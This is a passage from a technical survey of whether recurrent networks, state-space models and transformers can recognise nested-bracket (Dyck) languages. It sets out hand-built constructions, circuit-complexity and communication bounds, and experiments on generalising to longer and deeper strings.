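These constructions use hand-chosen weights, so they show what a network can express. To test whether training finds equally good solutions, Hewitt and colleagues trained LSTMs with exactly 3m⌈log k⌉ − m hidden units on Dyck-(k,m), for k = 2, 8, 32 and 128 and m = 3 and 5. The smallest had 6 hidden units and the largest 100. Training strings had at most 84 symbols for m = 3 and 180 for m = 5. Strings of these maximum lengths fill and empty the stack about three times on average. Test strings were longer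 than any training string, up to twice the maximum training length.

The score covers only closing brackets. A prediction counts as correct if the model gives the right closing bracket more than 80% of the total probability it assigns to closing brackets. The score is the average of the results over distances. After 20 million training symbols, the error was below 10^-4 for every combination of k and m.

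To achieve this result, the networks must have learned something that carries over from one combination of brackets to another, because memorising the automaton can't explain it. With 128 bracket types and a cap of 5, there are over 34 billion possible stacks, and the training data contained about 0.03% of them. Only 31% of the stacks in the test data had occurred in training. Hewitt and colleagues suspect the networks learned stack-like operations, but they did not look inside the networks to check.

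The experiment tests length and new combinations of brackets, but not depth. The cap is the same in training and testing, so a network trained on m = 5 never processes a sixth open bracket. A network with a perfect score could still overflow in either of the ways described above or, since networks of this size have spare memory, handle many more levels without overflowing. The score also doesn't measure whether the model stops opening brackets at the cap or ends strings at the right time. Hewitt and colleagues argue that a counter is enough to do both.

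### Counting is easier than stacking

Weiss and colleagues had already shown that an LSTM can count by adding 1 to a unit of its cell state, or subtracting 1 from it, at each step. In simple recurrent networks and in gated recurrent units (GRUs), a close relative of the LSTM, the state must stay between −1 and 1, which is too small a range for a count that grows in steps of 1. The team trained an LSTM and a GRU on strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. The LSTM was reliable up to n = 256, but the GRU began accepting strings with one b too many at n = 39, within its training range.

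The LSTM's counter was imprecise because, as Weiss and colleagues explain, the trained gates don't open or close completely. A unit might go up by 0.99 for each a and down by only 0.98 for each b. The error is harmless on short strings but accumulates on longer ones. The hand-built stacks avoid this drift by assuming gates that are exactly 0 or 1, which training doesn't guarantee.

In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) compared strings with one bracket type to strings with two. They trained small networks on 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols, then tested them on new strings in the same length range and on strings of 52 to 100 symbols. A string counted as correct only if the network predicted the full set of legal next symbols at every position.

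| Language | LSTM units | Median accuracy, short strings | Median accuracy, long strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Two bracket types that may cross | 4 | 100% | 99.35% |
| Dyck-2 | 4 | 31.29% | 0.20% |

In the middle row's language, each bracket type must balance separately, but the types may overlap, so `( [ ) ]` is allowed. Two counters are enough to track this, and the LSTM learned the task almost perfectly. Dyck-2 has the same symbols and differs only in that the order of the open brackets matters. On Dyck-2, the best of ten LSTMs got only 48.24% of the short strings and 1.46% of the long ones right.

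Easier scoring can hide this failure. Suzgun and colleagues tested a four-unit LSTM only on predicting the last closing bracket of each Dyck-2 string. It was always correct, but its cell state suggested a complicated form of counting rather than a stack.

The results of Hewitt and colleagues with two bracket types show that LSTMs can learn to track nesting. Their experiment differs from that of Suzgun and colleagues in several respects. By the formula 3m⌈log k⌉ − m, four units are enough for two bracket types only up to depth 2, whereas a string of 50 symbols can reach depth 25. The networks of Suzgun and colleagues also had far less training data, and a single wrong prediction made a string count as wrong. Their result is good evidence that small LSTMs learn counters more readily than stacks, but it is weaker evidence about larger networks and low depth limits.

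Sennhauser and Berwick (2018), in *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, concluded that LSTMs rely on statistical approximation and don't learn the rules. According to the summary in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2021), the number of hidden units needed to keep the error within 5% grew exponentially with depth or distance. The construction of Hewitt and colleagues needs only linear growth with depth, so the exponential growth must come from the solutions that training found in that set-up, not from a limit of the architecture.

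### Memory that grows with the string

*A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) puts these differences into a general scheme by comparing how many bits each architecture's state can hold after n symbols. The analysis covers saturated networks, whose weights are so large that every squashing function acts as a step. It does not fix the precision in advance, so a count can keep growing. Simple networks and GRUs hold a constant number of bits, LSTMs hold on the order of log n, and networks with an external stack can reach the order of n.

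These three levels match what a deterministic machine needs to read Dyck-(k,m), Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 in one pass, so a saturated LSTM cannot recognize Dyck-2 even with unlimited counters. Merrill and colleagues conjecture that this extends to ordinary, unsaturated networks, and training experiments on other languages give the conjecture some support.

An external stack avoids the limit by separating the memory from the network that controls it. In the Stack-RNN, which Joulin and Mikolov introduced in 2015, a recurrent network outputs a weight for each stack operation at every step, and the new stack is a weighted mixture of the results. If the weight for pushing is 0.9, the new top is nine-tenths the new item and one-tenth whatever the other operations would have left there. This mixing makes the stack differentiable, so ordinary training can adjust when the network pushes and pops. Because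 the stack can grow with the string, a network with fixed weights is no longer restricted to a fixed number of states.

Such networks learn what the four-unit LSTMs could not. *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019) reports that three designs with added memory learned Dyck languages with up to six bracket types. The same group's paper on counting describes an earlier network by Jean-Philippe Bernardy, with stack-like units, that had no trouble with longer and deeper strings. The group considered it too specialised to be a practical model of natural language. An architecture with a built-in stack already contains much of the solution, so its success shows little about whether a general-purpose network would find the same solution.

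### State-space models

Newer recurrent designs have an even simpler update than the LSTM. In a state-space model, each layer computes

h_t = A(x_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + B(x_t)

where the gate A and the increment B depend on the layer's current input but not on its state. This lets the model process all the positions of a training string in parallel. It also rules out both constructions of Hewitt and colleagues within a single layer. The LSTM's gates depend on where the top of the stack is, which is part of the state, and the simple network moves brackets from one set of units to another.

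*The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) proves that a two-layer state space model can handle Dyck-(k,m) without simulating a stack. The number of units it needs is proportional to m log k, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. The first layer counts the current depth by adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. The second layer has one register for each depth and stores the latest opening bracket at that depth. To predict the next closing bracket, the model reads the register for the current depth.

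For the prefix `( [ ] {`, the first register holds `(` throughout. The second register holds `[` after the second symbol and still holds it after the third, because the model doesn't erase a register when a bracket closes. The leftover `[` has no effect, since the depth is then 1 and the model reads the first register. The fourth symbol overwrites `[` with `{`.

Sarrof and colleagues also show that when the gates are never negative, as in Mamba, a widely used state-space design from 2023, the regular languages such models can handle at finite precision are exactly the star-free ones. These include every Dyck-(k,m) but not the language of strings with an even number of 1s. On a long run of 1s, the model's state settles towards a fixed value, while the correct answer keeps alternating. A model that passes a bracket test may therefore still fail on this language, even though an automaton needs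 only two states for it, compared with more than a billion for Dyck-(8,10).

They then trained Mamba on Dyck-(8,10) strings of up to 700 symbols and tested it on strings of 700 to 1,400. Two layers were enough for essentially perfect results at every width they tried. As in the LSTM experiment, the depth cap was the same in training and testing, so the test never reached an eleventh open bracket. In their construction, the counter could reach 11, but there is no register for that depth, and the proof doesn't specify what the second layer should then do. If it left the registers unchanged, the model would lose only the eleventh bracket and could still close the ten below it. By contrast, when the cap is exceeded, the LSTM stack loses everything and the simple network loses the oldest bracket.

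## Can a transformer handle nesting of any depth?

A transformer doesn't have the memory limit of a recurrent network, because it can attend to every symbol in the string. But it has a fixed number of layers, so it must match all the brackets in a set number of steps, no matter how many brackets there are or how deeply they nest.

The answer depends on how theorists simplify the transformer. Their models differ mainly in how attention selects positions and in how many bits the network uses for each number. Some can match brackets nested to any depth, others only up to a fixed depth, and some fail even when the depth is capped at 2.

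### Hard attention

Each layer of a transformer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. In hard attention, a head reads only the position with the highest score. Real transformers use soft attention, the weighted average described earlier, but trained heads often put most of their weight on one or a few positions.

Michael Hahn proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that no hard-attention transformer recognises Dyck-1. None can recognise Dyck-2 either, since such a network could also check strings that happen to use only one bracket type. For any given network, the proof constructs strings that the network must misclassify:

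1. Choose a small share of the symbols and fix them so that they attract the attention of the first-layer heads. Each of these heads then depends on only a few of the symbols that are still free.
2. Treat the first layer as part of the way the network encodes its input. The network is now one layer shorter.
3. Repeat until no attention layers are left.

At the end, most of the symbols are still free, but the output depends on at most c of them, and c does not grow with the length n. For Dyck-1, Hahn makes the first fifth of the string opening brackets and the last fifth closing brackets, then fixes up to another tenth to draw the attention heads to fixed symbols, which leaves at least half of the string free. If the string is long enough, Hahn can make it correctly or incorrectly nested by changing only free symbols that don't affect the output, so the network gives the same answer in both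 cases.

The proof makes no assumption about precision, position codes or the functions the network computes at each position. But it needs deeply nested strings, because the strings it uses begin with n/5 opening brackets. No string of Dyck-(k,m) begins this way once n is larger than 5m, so the theorem does not cover the capped languages.

Depth alone does not prevent recognition either, since a hard-attention network can recognise strings of n opening brackets followed by n closing ones for any n. One head finds the length of the string, and another searches for a closing bracket in the first half or an opening bracket in the second. A single misplaced symbol is enough to rule a string out of this language, whereas in Dyck-1 later symbols can make up for almost any choice of symbols in the middle.

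### Soft attention and the influence of one symbol

Hahn's result for soft attention is weaker. It assumes that the network's weights are fixed and that its operations are Lipschitz continuous, which means that the change in an operation's output is at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Attention scores then stay within a fixed range, so each position in an input of length n receives at most a constant times 1/n of the attention. Changing any one symbol except the last therefore changes the final vector by at most a constant times 1/n.

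Hahn applies this to Dyck-2 strings from a random grammar. At each placeholder, the grammar produces a new pair of brackets with probability p, with both types equally likely, and otherwise produces nothing. The network has to predict the next symbol. A prefix of any length has at least a fixed probability P₀ of ending in a closing bracket while other brackets are still open. In that case, the correct closing bracket depends on the type of one earlier symbol. Switching that symbol from `(` to `[` changes the correct answer but barely changes the network's predictions, so on long strings the network does no better than chance at choosing between `)` and `]`.

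The theorem states this as a bound on cross-entropy, the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gives to the actual next symbol. As n grows, the network's cross-entropy stays above the best possible value by at least a constant, P₀(1 − p) log 2. The bound doesn't limit accuracy, because a network that always gives the correct bracket 50.1% and the wrong one 49.9% ranks them correctly every time but still has poor cross-entropy.

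The argument also depends little on depth. The prefix `( [ ] [ ] [ ] … [ ]` never goes deeper than 2, and the only closing bracket allowed next is `)`. If the first symbol were `[`, the only closing bracket allowed would be `]`. So the same reasoning applies to long strings of Dyck-(2,2), where depth is capped at 2. A soft-attention network that predicts closing brackets confidently on long strings must violate one of the argument's assumptions.

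### Matching brackets from the inside out

Yao and colleagues responded with two constructions. The first, a hard-attention network with m + 1 layers, recognises Dyck-(k,m). Each position stores its bracket type, whether the bracket opens or closes, its position as the fraction i/n, and two bits that record whether the bracket has been matched and whether there has been an error.

In each of the first m layers, an opening bracket finds the nearest unmatched bracket to its right, and a closing bracket finds the nearest one to its left. If the two form a pair of the same type, both become matched. If one opens and the other closes but their types differ, the network records an error. If both open or both close, nothing changes. The string `( [ ] { ( ) } )` has depth 3 and takes four layers:

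| Layer | Unmatched brackets at the start | Pairs matched in this layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `( [ ] { ( ) } )` | `[ ]` and the inner `( )` |
| 2 | `( { } )` | `{ }` |
| 3 | `( )` | the outer `( )` |
| 4 | none | none; the network accepts |

A head finds the nearest unmatched bracket on the left by giving each earlier position j the score j/n, minus 1 if the bracket there is already matched, so the latest unmatched bracket scores highest. In the last layer, a head checks for any position with an error or an unmatched bracket, and the network accepts if there is none.

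Each layer removes one level of nesting everywhere in the string at once, so the number of layers needed depends on the depth, not the length. After m layers, a string of depth m + 1 has its inner m levels paired correctly but still has an unmatched outer pair, so the network rejects it, as the cap requires. Raising the cap by one takes another layer in this design.

The fraction i/n needs about log₂ n bits to give each position a distinct code, or 20 bits for a million symbols. Yao and colleagues also stated an incorrect theorem that every hard-attention network for Dyck-(k,2) needs precision that grows at least in proportion to log n. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, showed that hard-attention networks can recognise every star-free language, including every Dyck-(k,m), without any position codes. They report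 that one of the earlier paper's co-authors has agreed that a lemma in it is false.

Their networks use masks and a tie-breaking rule instead of position codes. If a head sees only the positions to its left, gives all unmatched brackets the same score and picks the rightmost of them, it finds the nearest unmatched bracket. The networks can also work without looking to the right, although Altabaa and colleagues point out that converting a program that looks both ways into one that looks only left can make it exponentially larger. As the paper's title indicates, without position codes these networks recognise exactly the star-free languages, so each of them fails on Dyck-1 at some depth.

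### Finding the open bracket by its depth

The second construction generates Dyck-(k,m) with only two layers, whatever the depth limit m, and never uses later tokens. Like the state-space model of Sarrof and colleagues, it first computes the depth and then uses it to find the correct bracket.

1. In the first layer, every position gives equal attention to itself and all earlier positions. Opening brackets contribute +1 and closing brackets −1, so the average at position i is the depth divided by i.
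2. A feed-forward network turns this average into a vector whose direction depends only on the depth.
3. In the second layer, each position finds the latest opening bracket with the same depth as its own. The partner of that bracket is the only closing bracket allowed next.

| Position | Symbol | Depth | Average | Latest opening bracket at that depth | Closing bracket allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
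| 1 | `(` | 1 | 1/1 | `(` at 1 | `)` |
| 2 | `[` | 2 | 2/2 | `[` at 2 | `]` |
| 3 | `]` | 1 | 1/3 | `(` at 1 | `)` |
| 4 | `{` | 2 | 2/4 | `{` at 4 | `}` |
| 5 | `(` | 3 | 3/5 | `(` at 5 | `)` |
| 6 | `)` | 2 | 2/6 | `{` at 4 | `}` |
| 7 | `}` | 1 | 1/7 | `(` at 1 | `)` |
| 8 | `)` | 0 | 0/8 | start marker | none; the string may end |

Two opening brackets before position 6, `[` and `{`, have depth 2. The network has to use the later one, `{`, because the depth dropped below 2 when `[` closed and could only return to 2 through a new opening bracket.

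An average alone does not determine the depth. Positions 1 and 3 both have depth 1, but their averages are 1 and 1/3. Position 2 also has an average of 1, but its depth is different. Yao and colleagues solve this with layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales each vector to a fixed size. The network forms a vector from d/i and (m + 2 − d)/i, where d is the depth at position i. Both numbers contain the factor 1/i, so rescaling removes it and leaves a direction that depends only on d.

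The second layer then scores an earlier position j as

20m² (v_i · v_j) + j/n + 2o_j

where v_i and v_j are the depth vectors, scaled to length 1, and o_j is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The product v_i · v_j is 1 if the depths are equal and less than 1 − 1/(10m²) if they differ. An opening bracket at the right depth therefore scores more than 20m² + 2, while everything else scores at most 20m² + 1. Among the opening brackets at the right depth, j/n favours the latest.

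Each position needs only about log k numbers per layer, whatever the depth limit. A recurrent network has to store the whole stack, but the transformer leaves the brackets in the input and looks up the one it needs.

### Removing the cap

Yao and colleagues prove in their Theorem B.3 that the same design works for Dyck-k with no cap on depth. A string of length n can't be deeper than n, so they replace m with n in the formula for the depth vectors, which gives every possible depth its own direction. The directions for neighbouring depths are then much closer together, and their dot products may differ from 1 by only about 1/(10n²), so they shrink the position term from j/n to j/n³ to keep it from outweighing a difference in depth. The network still has only two layers, but it must receive n as part of its input.

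This does not contradict Hahn's theorem about hard attention, because the first layer averages over all positions, which a hard-attention head cannot do. It also does not contradict the theorem about soft attention, because layer normalisation doesn't have a bounded Lipschitz constant. For example, with a cap of 10, two strings of 1,001 symbols can differ in one bracket and end at depths 1 and 3. Before rescaling, their depth vectors are about (0.001, 0.011) and (0.003, 0.009), where the first entry is the average. After rescaling, they point about 5° and 18° from the second axis. Layer normalisation has magnified a difference of order 1/n into one that doesn't shrink with string length, so its Lipschitz constant can grow in proportion to n.

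The second layer breaks another of Hahn's assumptions. It has to read a single bracket, and Yao and colleagues describe it as a hard-attention head. Softmax, the function that turns scores into weights, can approximate hard attention only if the best score is well above the rest. In the capped version, the scores of two candidates at the same depth may differ by as little as 1/n. For their hard-attention construction, which has gaps of the same size, Yao and colleagues multiply the scores by a factor of at least the order of n log n. Gaps of 1/n³ would require a still larger factor. The networks for strings of a thousand and a million symbols therefore have the same layout but different position codes and score scales.

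The precision also has to grow with the length of the string. In a string of length n, the depth can take about n/2 different values, so the depth vector needs at least log₂(n/2) bits in total, or 19 bits for a million symbols. That is little memory for a network that already stores a vector for each symbol. Yao and colleagues add that training may not find the unbounded solution in practice.

### Matching brackets by counting

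*Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) avoids position codes and rescaled scores. It defines C-RASP, a small programming language in which the only way to move information between positions is to count how many positions so far satisfy some condition. Programs can also add, subtract and compare counts and combine true-or-false values. The paper proves that every C-RASP program translates into a soft-attention transformer that works for inputs of any length.

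Their program for Dyck-1 has seven lines. The table shows what each line computes on the incorrect string `( ) ) (`:

| Line | Definition | 1: `(` | 2: `)` | 3: `)` | 4: `(` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | number of `(` so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closed | number of `)` so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Violation | Opened < Closed | no | no | yes | no |
| Violations | number of violations so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
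| Matched | Violations = 0 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Balanced | Opened = Closed | no | yes | no | yes |
| Accept | Matched and Balanced | no | yes | no | no |

The program's answer is the value of the last line at the last position. The string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but the program rejects it because of the violation at position 3.

A transformer can compute each count with a head that attends equally to all positions so far. Attention takes an average, so at position i the head outputs the count divided by i + 1 (the extra 1 comes from a start marker). Both counts in a comparison have the same divisor, so the transformer can compare them without undoing the division.

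Limiting the depth takes only one more comparison. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives a program for Dyck-(1,4) that checks that the number of open brackets is between 0 and 4 at every position and is 0 at the end. Raising the limit from 4 to 400 would only change the constant, while the hard-attention construction of Yao and colleagues would need 396 more layers.

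With several bracket types, the program also has to compare types. For every Dyck-(k,m), Altabaa and colleagues wrote a program that keeps two counts for each combination of depth and type, one for opening brackets and one for closing brackets. Opening and closing brackets alternate at any one depth, so the first closing bracket of the wrong type raises the closing count for that type above its opening count. In `( [ ) ]`, the `)` closes a bracket at depth 2, where no `(` has opened. The closing count is then 1 and the opening count is 0, so the program rejects the string. For Dyck-(8,10), the program keeps 160 of these counts, plus three more for the overall depth and the violations.

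This method doesn't extend to unlimited depth, because the number of counts grows with the cap and a program has a fixed number of lines. No other C-RASP program can handle unlimited depth with two bracket types either. After n symbols, each count is a whole number between 0 and n. If a program with 100 counts has read 2,000 opening brackets, its counts can take at most 2,001^100 combinations of values, or about 2^1,097. There are 2^2,000 possible stacks, so some different stacks must produce the same counts. A program with more counts fails in the same way on longer strings. C-RASP therefore covers Dyck-1 and every Dyck-(k,m), but not Dyck-2.

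The transformer of Yao and colleagues overcomes this limit because it can look up a particular bracket, which C-RASP can't express in general. It also relies on precision that grows with the input length. According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, C-RASP is exactly as powerful as transformers whose precision is fixed outside the attention operation but may grow inside it. Such transformers cannot recognise Dyck-2.

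Transformers become weaker still if precision is also fixed inside attention. They then have the same expressive power as a logic that can express only whether something has occurred earlier in the string. They therefore fail on Dyck-(1,2), since even the richer logic described earlier, which can also refer to the previous symbol, cannot define that language. Hard-attention networks with fixed precision succeed on the same language because a hard-attention head can pick out one position in a string of any length, whereas soft attention with fixed precision cannot do so once the string is long enough.

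### Brackets and circuits

Complexity theorists measure parallel computation with circuits. A circuit consists of simple gates arranged in layers, and a family of circuits has one circuit for each input length. In the class TC0, the number of layers is the same for every input length, and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with that length. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or majority, which is true if more than half of its inputs are true. All gates except NOT can take any number of inputs. AC0 is defined in the same way but without majority gates.

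These classes suit transformers because a transformer also does a fixed number of rounds of parallel work. As Altabaa and colleagues explain, AC0 circuits can simulate any hard-attention transformer, and TC0 circuits can simulate soft-attention transformers whose precision grows in proportion to log n. Dyck-1 is not in AC0, which gives a second proof that hard attention can't recognise it. Soft-attention transformers with constant precision are also confined to AC0 if they round the result of every arithmetic operation, so any transformer of this kind needs growing precision to handle unbounded depth.

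TC0 contains Dyck-k for every k, as the following circuit shows. Majority gates can count brackets, so a few layers are enough to compute the nesting depth at every position. For each pair of positions i and j, the circuit then tests whether the bracket opened at i closes at j, meaning that j is the first later position where the depth falls below its value at i. If so, it checks that the bracket types match. A string of 1,000 symbols has about 500,000 pairs, but the circuit checks them in parallel, so deeper nesting doesn't need more layers.

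As far as anyone knows, matching the brackets in an expression is easier than evaluating it. The class NC1 contains TC0. Its circuits use gates with at most two inputs each, but the number of layers may grow in proportion to log n. Evaluating nested Boolean formulas such as `((1 AND 0) OR (NOT (0 AND 1)))` is NC1-complete: the problem is in NC1, and a much simpler computation can translate every other problem in NC1 into it. If TC0 circuits could evaluate all such formulas, the two classes would be equal. Theorists widely believe that the classes differ, but Altabaa and colleagues state this as an assumption. Hahn observes that proving soft-attention transformers cannot evaluate Boolean formulas perfectly would also prove that the classes differ. This helps explain why the theorem on soft attention concerns cross-entropy instead of accuracy.

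Ranking tasks by circuit complexity gives a different order from ranking them by number of automaton states. Consider a task in which each symbol stands for a way of rearranging five objects, and the model must decide whether the whole string returns them to their original order. An automaton needs only 120 states for this, one for each order, yet the task is NC1-complete. Dyck-(8,10) needs over a billion states but is in TC0. A recurrent network can solve the rearrangement task with seven bits of memory, but no fixed amount of memory is enough to recognise Dyck-2. A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't solve the rearrangement task, but the TC0 limit doesn't rule out recognising Dyck-2.

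### One layer is too few

Both of Yao and colleagues' constructions need at least two layers. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that one layer is not enough even for Dyck-(2,2), unless the layer is very wide. A one-layer transformer that recognises this language on strings of length n must satisfy

width × heads ≥ (n − 1) / (3(p + log n))

where p is the number of bits per number. The width has to grow almost in proportion to the length, although the depth never exceeds 2.

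The proof again treats the network as a way for two people to communicate, but here one holds the symbols at odd positions and the other holds those at even positions. In `( ) [ ] [ ]`, the first person has all the opening brackets and the second has all the closing ones, so they have to compare every pair. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that deciding membership takes at least n − 1 bits of communication. With a one-layer transformer, each person can add up the attention contributions of their own symbols and send only the totals, which takes 3(p + log n) bits for each unit of width in each head. Together these must come to at least n − 1 bits, which gives the bound.

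This limit does not apply to recurrent networks, because they read from left to right and need to store only the open brackets, at most two at a time. It does not apply to two-layer transformers either, because the first layer can compute a property of each symbol, such as its depth, before the second layer compares symbols.

For strings of a million symbols and 16-bit numbers, width times the number of heads must be at least about 9,300. Large models easily exceed that, so the bound would not rule them out even with a single layer. The bound also doesn't explain failures on short strings. In the experiments of Bhattamishra and colleagues, a one-layer transformer of width 256 began to perform poorly on strings of more than 100 symbols, where the bound is close to 1.

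### Seven theories compared

Altabaa and colleagues collected the verdicts of seven general theories of what transformers can do. Five of them have already appeared here or follow directly from the results above. The other two model communication:

- Massively parallel computation (MPC) treats positions as separate machines that each hold a small part of the input and exchange messages in rounds. A task is easy if a constant number of rounds is enough.
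- The bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO) cuts the input in two and limits what can pass from the first part to the second. A task is easy if a fixed number of summary bits and a fixed number of selected symbols are enough for inputs of every length.

| Theory | Main assumption | Bounded depth | Unbounded depth | Proven link to transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | hard attention to earlier positions, no position codes | easy | hard | exact match |
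| AC0 | hard attention in both directions | easy | hard | upper bound |
| TC0 | soft attention, precision of order log n | easy | easy | upper bound |
| C-RASP | equal attention to all positions so far | easy | easy for Dyck-1, hard for Dyck-2 | lower bound |
| MPC | messages between positions, unlimited work at each | easy | easy | upper bound; a lower bound if width may grow |
| BAPO | limited flow from earlier to later symbols, unlimited work at each | easy | hard | none |
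| Sensitivity | tasks are hard to learn if flipping one input bit often changes the answer | no verdict | no verdict | concerns learning, not expressivity |

All six theories that apply to Dyck languages imply that bounded depth is easy for a transformer, and their conclusions differ only when depth is unbounded. None of them covers a transformer with one layer or with fixed precision throughout. They all assume that the network answers in a single pass, without writing out intermediate steps.

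A task that counts as hard in the BAPO framework may be only mildly demanding. Altabaa and colleagues prove that a BAPO model with a summary bits and b selected symbols can recognise Dyck-1 on strings of up to N symbols only if a + log₂(b + 1) is at least log₂ N − 4. For a million symbols, this lower bound is about 16 bits. The task counts as hard because the bound grows without limit as N increases, but it grows very slowly.

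"Easy" means different things in different rows. C-RASP gives a lower bound, so if a task has a C-RASP program, some transformer can do it. TC0 is an upper bound because TC0 circuits can simulate soft-attention transformers. Such transformers therefore can't do any task outside TC0, and they may be unable to do some tasks inside it. Theorists have proved that fixed-precision transformers can't do some TC0 tasks, and they conjecture the same for precision of order log n. Dyck-2 is marked easy for TC0 only because this bound doesn't rule it out.

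The AC0 bound proves that transformers with hard attention cannot recognise Dyck-1 at every depth. Dyck-2's absence from C-RASP shows only that equal attention to all earlier positions isn't enough to recognise it. Explicit programs show that transformers can recognise depth-capped Dyck languages and, without hard attention, Dyck-1 at any depth. For Dyck-2 at any depth, the evidence is Yao and colleagues' two-layer network, which needs the string's length as an input, numerical precision that increases with that length, and attention scores whose scale also grows with it.

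## How do trained models do on nesting deeper than their training data?

Ordinary transformers trained on shallow nesting make many more mistakes on deeper nesting, even though hand-built transformers can handle it. Few experiments measure this directly. Most lengthen the test strings without raising the depth cap, and some increase length and depth together.

### Longer strings under the same cap

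In a 2021 experiment, Yao and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of Dyck-(8,10) with up to 700 symbols, then tested them on strings of 701 to 1,400 symbols. They compared three positional encodings, which are ways of telling the network where each symbol stands:

- fixed sine and cosine values of different frequencies, added to the symbol's vector
- a learned vector for each position, also added to the symbol's vector
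- a single number, the position divided by 6,000, in an entry of its own.

On new strings of up to 700 symbols, all three encodings gave nearly perfect accuracy on closing brackets when the network had at least two layers. On the longer strings, only the single-number encoding did, and it still worked with ten layers.

Learned vectors fail because no training string reaches position 701, so training never adjusts the vectors from there on. The sine and cosine encoding supplies values for those positions, but the network never used them in training. The single-number encoding also leaves its training range, but the number keeps rising steadily, so a rule such as "prefer the later of two brackets" can still work.

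The single number is also the only encoding that doesn't mix with the symbol's own vector, so the comparison changes two things at once. The single number did worse than learned vectors when Yao and colleagues trained models to fill in hidden words in Wikipedia text, ending with a validation loss of 1.55 against 1.31 (lower is better).

With the single number, transformers also needed smaller vectors than LSTMs. A two-layer transformer passed 95% on the longer strings with 30 numbers per layer, while an LSTM needed 50. Further tests covered 16 languages, with 2 to 128 bracket types and depth caps from 3 to 15. The two-layer transformers stayed above 94% on longer strings in every language, and five-layer ones did about as well. The LSTMs, which had at most 50 units, fell below 80% on three of the largest languages, even at the training lengths.

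The hand-built LSTM stacks with binary codes would need 200 to 300 units for those three languages. But 50 units of 16 bits each can store 800 bits, and the largest of the three languages requires only about 105. A shortage of bits therefore doesn't explain the failure, although nobody has shown that an LSTM could use its bits that efficiently.

More recent tests are stricter. Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers on strings of 8 to 32 bracket pairs and tested them on up to 256 pairs. They trained each of 27 configurations (three model sizes with nine positional encodings) five times with different random seeds. After every symbol, the model had to predict exactly the set of symbols that could come next, and a string counted as correct only if every set was correct. To solve a language, a single trained model had to get at least 90% of strings right at every length.

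In a separate experiment, they trained and tested a four-layer transformer on sequences of one length at a time. The model used rotary encoding, which rotates each vector by an angle proportional to its position before attention compares the vectors.

| Language | Trained and tested at the same length | Trained on up to 32 pairs, tested on up to 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(1,4) | solved at every length up to 256 pairs | not solved |
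| Dyck-(2,4) | solved at every length up to 256 pairs | not solved |
| Dyck-1 | solved up to 64 pairs | solved by 1 of 135 models |
| Dyck-2 | solved up to 64 pairs | not solved |

The two capped languages are easy for transformers, according to every theory that applies to them. The first column supports this, since models trained at a given length worked at that length. But no model trained only on short strings stayed above the threshold up to 256 pairs.

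Some of this drop may come from the scoring. A string of 32 pairs has 65 scored positions, while one of 256 pairs has 513. A model that makes independent errors at 0.1% of positions, regardless of length, would get every position right in about 94% of the shorter strings but only 60% of the longer ones. It would fall below the threshold at 64 pairs without becoming any worse at tracking brackets.

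Yao and colleagues scored each closing bracket separately, using the same 80% rule as Hewitt and colleagues. But they averaged over all bracket pairs as they occurred, so the many short pairs dominated the score. A model could therefore get a nearly perfect score in their experiment and fail the one by Altabaa and colleagues.

Yao and colleagues tested strings only twice as long as those in training, while Altabaa and colleagues tested strings eight times as long. The nine encodings in the later study also didn't include the single-number encoding that had worked in 2021. The later result shows that common designs don't reliably generalise from short strings, but it doesn't rule out a transformer that can.

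A recurrent design can handle much longer strings. The model in *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* carries a set of vectors from one symbol to the next and applies the same attention-based block to them five times per symbol. After training on Dyck-(30,5) strings of at most 40 symbols, it predicted the next closing bracket correctly at about 80% of positions in strings of up to 100,000 symbols. Ordinary transformers, LSTMs and a newer version of Mamba lost accuracy on strings not much longer than those in training.

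These very long strings, though, consist of one open bracket followed by the same short pair repeated, as in `[()()()…`. Their depth never exceeds 2, so they are shallower than much of the training data. After each `(`, the model can get the answer from the symbol it has just read. It needs to remember the `[` at the start only after each `)`.

A model that no longer stores the first bracket can therefore still score 50%. If the fast-slow model gets all the easy positions right, its 80% overall score means about 60% on the hard ones, far better than chance with 30 bracket types. This shows that the model can often retain one bracket for a very long time, but it is no evidence that the model can handle a sixth open bracket.

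### Strings that are both longer and deeper

Without a cap on depth, longer strings tend to be deeper. A random string of 32 pairs typically reaches a depth of about 9, and one of 256 pairs about 27. The last two rows of the table therefore test length and depth together.

The column for training and testing at the same length gives the clearest sign that depth matters. At 256 pairs, the four-layer transformer learned both languages with a depth cap of 4 and neither of the uncapped ones. String length, the number of training strings and the number of training steps were the same with and without the cap. Removing the cap even makes one part of the task easier, because the model no longer has to predict when opening brackets become illegal.

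The models that failed on Dyck-1 at 128 pairs or more got between 20% and 33% of strings right. They may have learned little more than a fixed rule that does about as well. In Dyck-1, an opening bracket is always legal, and a closing bracket is legal whenever a bracket is open. A model that predicts as if a bracket were open everywhere except at the two ends of the string makes no mistakes on strings whose depth returns to zero only at the end, which make up about a quarter of long strings.

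Only one model generalised from 32 to 256 pairs on Dyck-1. It had a start-of-string marker but no positional encoding. This design fits the C-RASP program for Dyck-1, which counts brackets without using positions. The other four models with the same configuration failed, as did all the models in the other 26 configurations.

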